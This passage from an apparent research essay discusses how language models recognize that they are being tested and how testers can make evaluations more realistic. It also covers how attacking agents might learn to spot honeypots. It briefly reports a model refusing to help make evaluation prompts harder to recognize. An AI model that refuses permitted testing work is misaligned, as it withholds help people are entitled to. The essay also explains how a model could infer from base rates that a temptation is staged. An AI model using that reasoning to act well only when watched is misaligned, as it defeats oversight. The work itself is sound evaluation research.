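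A more realistic test should arouse less suspicion. In Bharadwaj and Kirk's study, the benchmark with the most realistic and detailed prompts drew the fewest remarks about testing. When Anthropic filtered needlessly implausible material out of its automated audits, Sonnet 4.5's awareness scores fell by about a fifth. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* automates part of this work. A probe scores how realistic a prompt looks to the model, and a second step rewrites the prompt without changing its meaning. On 371 role-playing prompts, the average realism score rose by 30%. However, a rewrite could raise this score and still contain signs of a test that the model detects but the probe doesn't measure.

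To be realistic, a test also has to fit what the model treats as true. Hobbhahn describes a test about a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model rejected the premise that anything called o4 or o5 existed, so the testers had to change the story. Models also don't always help make tests more realistic. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to make evaluation prompts harder to recognize, on the grounds that this would undermine safety testing.

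Tests built from real usage avoid many of these problems, since nobody has to invent the details. But real conversations rarely offer a chance to do something terrible, so the testers have to add one, and that can reveal the test. Suppose 1% of a model's training episodes contain a staged temptation, while 0.01% of real conversations contain a comparable one. If the model sees as many training episodes as real conversations, the odds are 100 to 1 that any temptation is staged, however naturally it is written. Putting less bait in training would lower those odds.

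Varying the tests removes superficial clues, such as a reused company name or a stock email. This variation is much safer when the developer never trains on the tests. If the developer does train on them, it may work like domain randomization and teach the model what all the tests have in common.

None of these remedies is complete, so testers should measure a model's awareness of being tested whenever they measure its conduct. Discarding the answers that mention a test isn't enough, because the model may suspect a test in other answers without saying so. Developers should avoid training a model not to mention tests. OpenAI warns that penalizing reasoning about tests, or the signal from a probe, may only teach the model to avoid detection.

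While Anthropic's staff were trying out Sonnet 4.5 for real programming work, another model reviewed about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's actions. It found a few careless ones, such as insecure settings, but no attempt to hide them. This is reassuring about everyday work, but it is weak evidence of how the model responds to rare temptations.

### From models under test to attackers

Models become good at spotting tests even though AI developers mostly don't want them to. Someone running an attacking agent can reward it directly for spotting decoys on a practice network, without worrying about whether it is hiding its reasoning or only pretending to behave. If unwanted test awareness can appear in a small training run, deliberate training should be able to make an agent at least as suspicious of decoys.

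Misplaced suspicion does more harm to an attacker, however. A model that mistakes a real request for a test and behaves well usually loses nothing, but an attacker that mistakes a real database for a decoy misses its target. The pattern AISI found in Sonnet 4.5, more suspicion without better judgment, would therefore do an attacker more harm than good. To train an agent to tell decoys from real targets, its owner would have to penalize it for missing targets as well as for touching decoys, and the decoys would have to differ from real targets in ways the agent could learn.

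The causes also differ in how well they carry over to new decoys. The text that models learn from includes published descriptions of honeypots and evaluations, so attackers may know something about honeypots without training on bait, though not about decoys that a company wrote for itself. General gains in reasoning should help attackers notice when a system doesn't make sense, whoever built it. Learning from bait carries over only if the practice decoys resemble the ones the attacker later meets.

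Many attackers rent or download a model instead of training their own, so they inherit the habits its developer's training produced. If that training has made the model quick to suspect a test, it may also suspect one on a victim's network, even if it has never practiced on a decoy.
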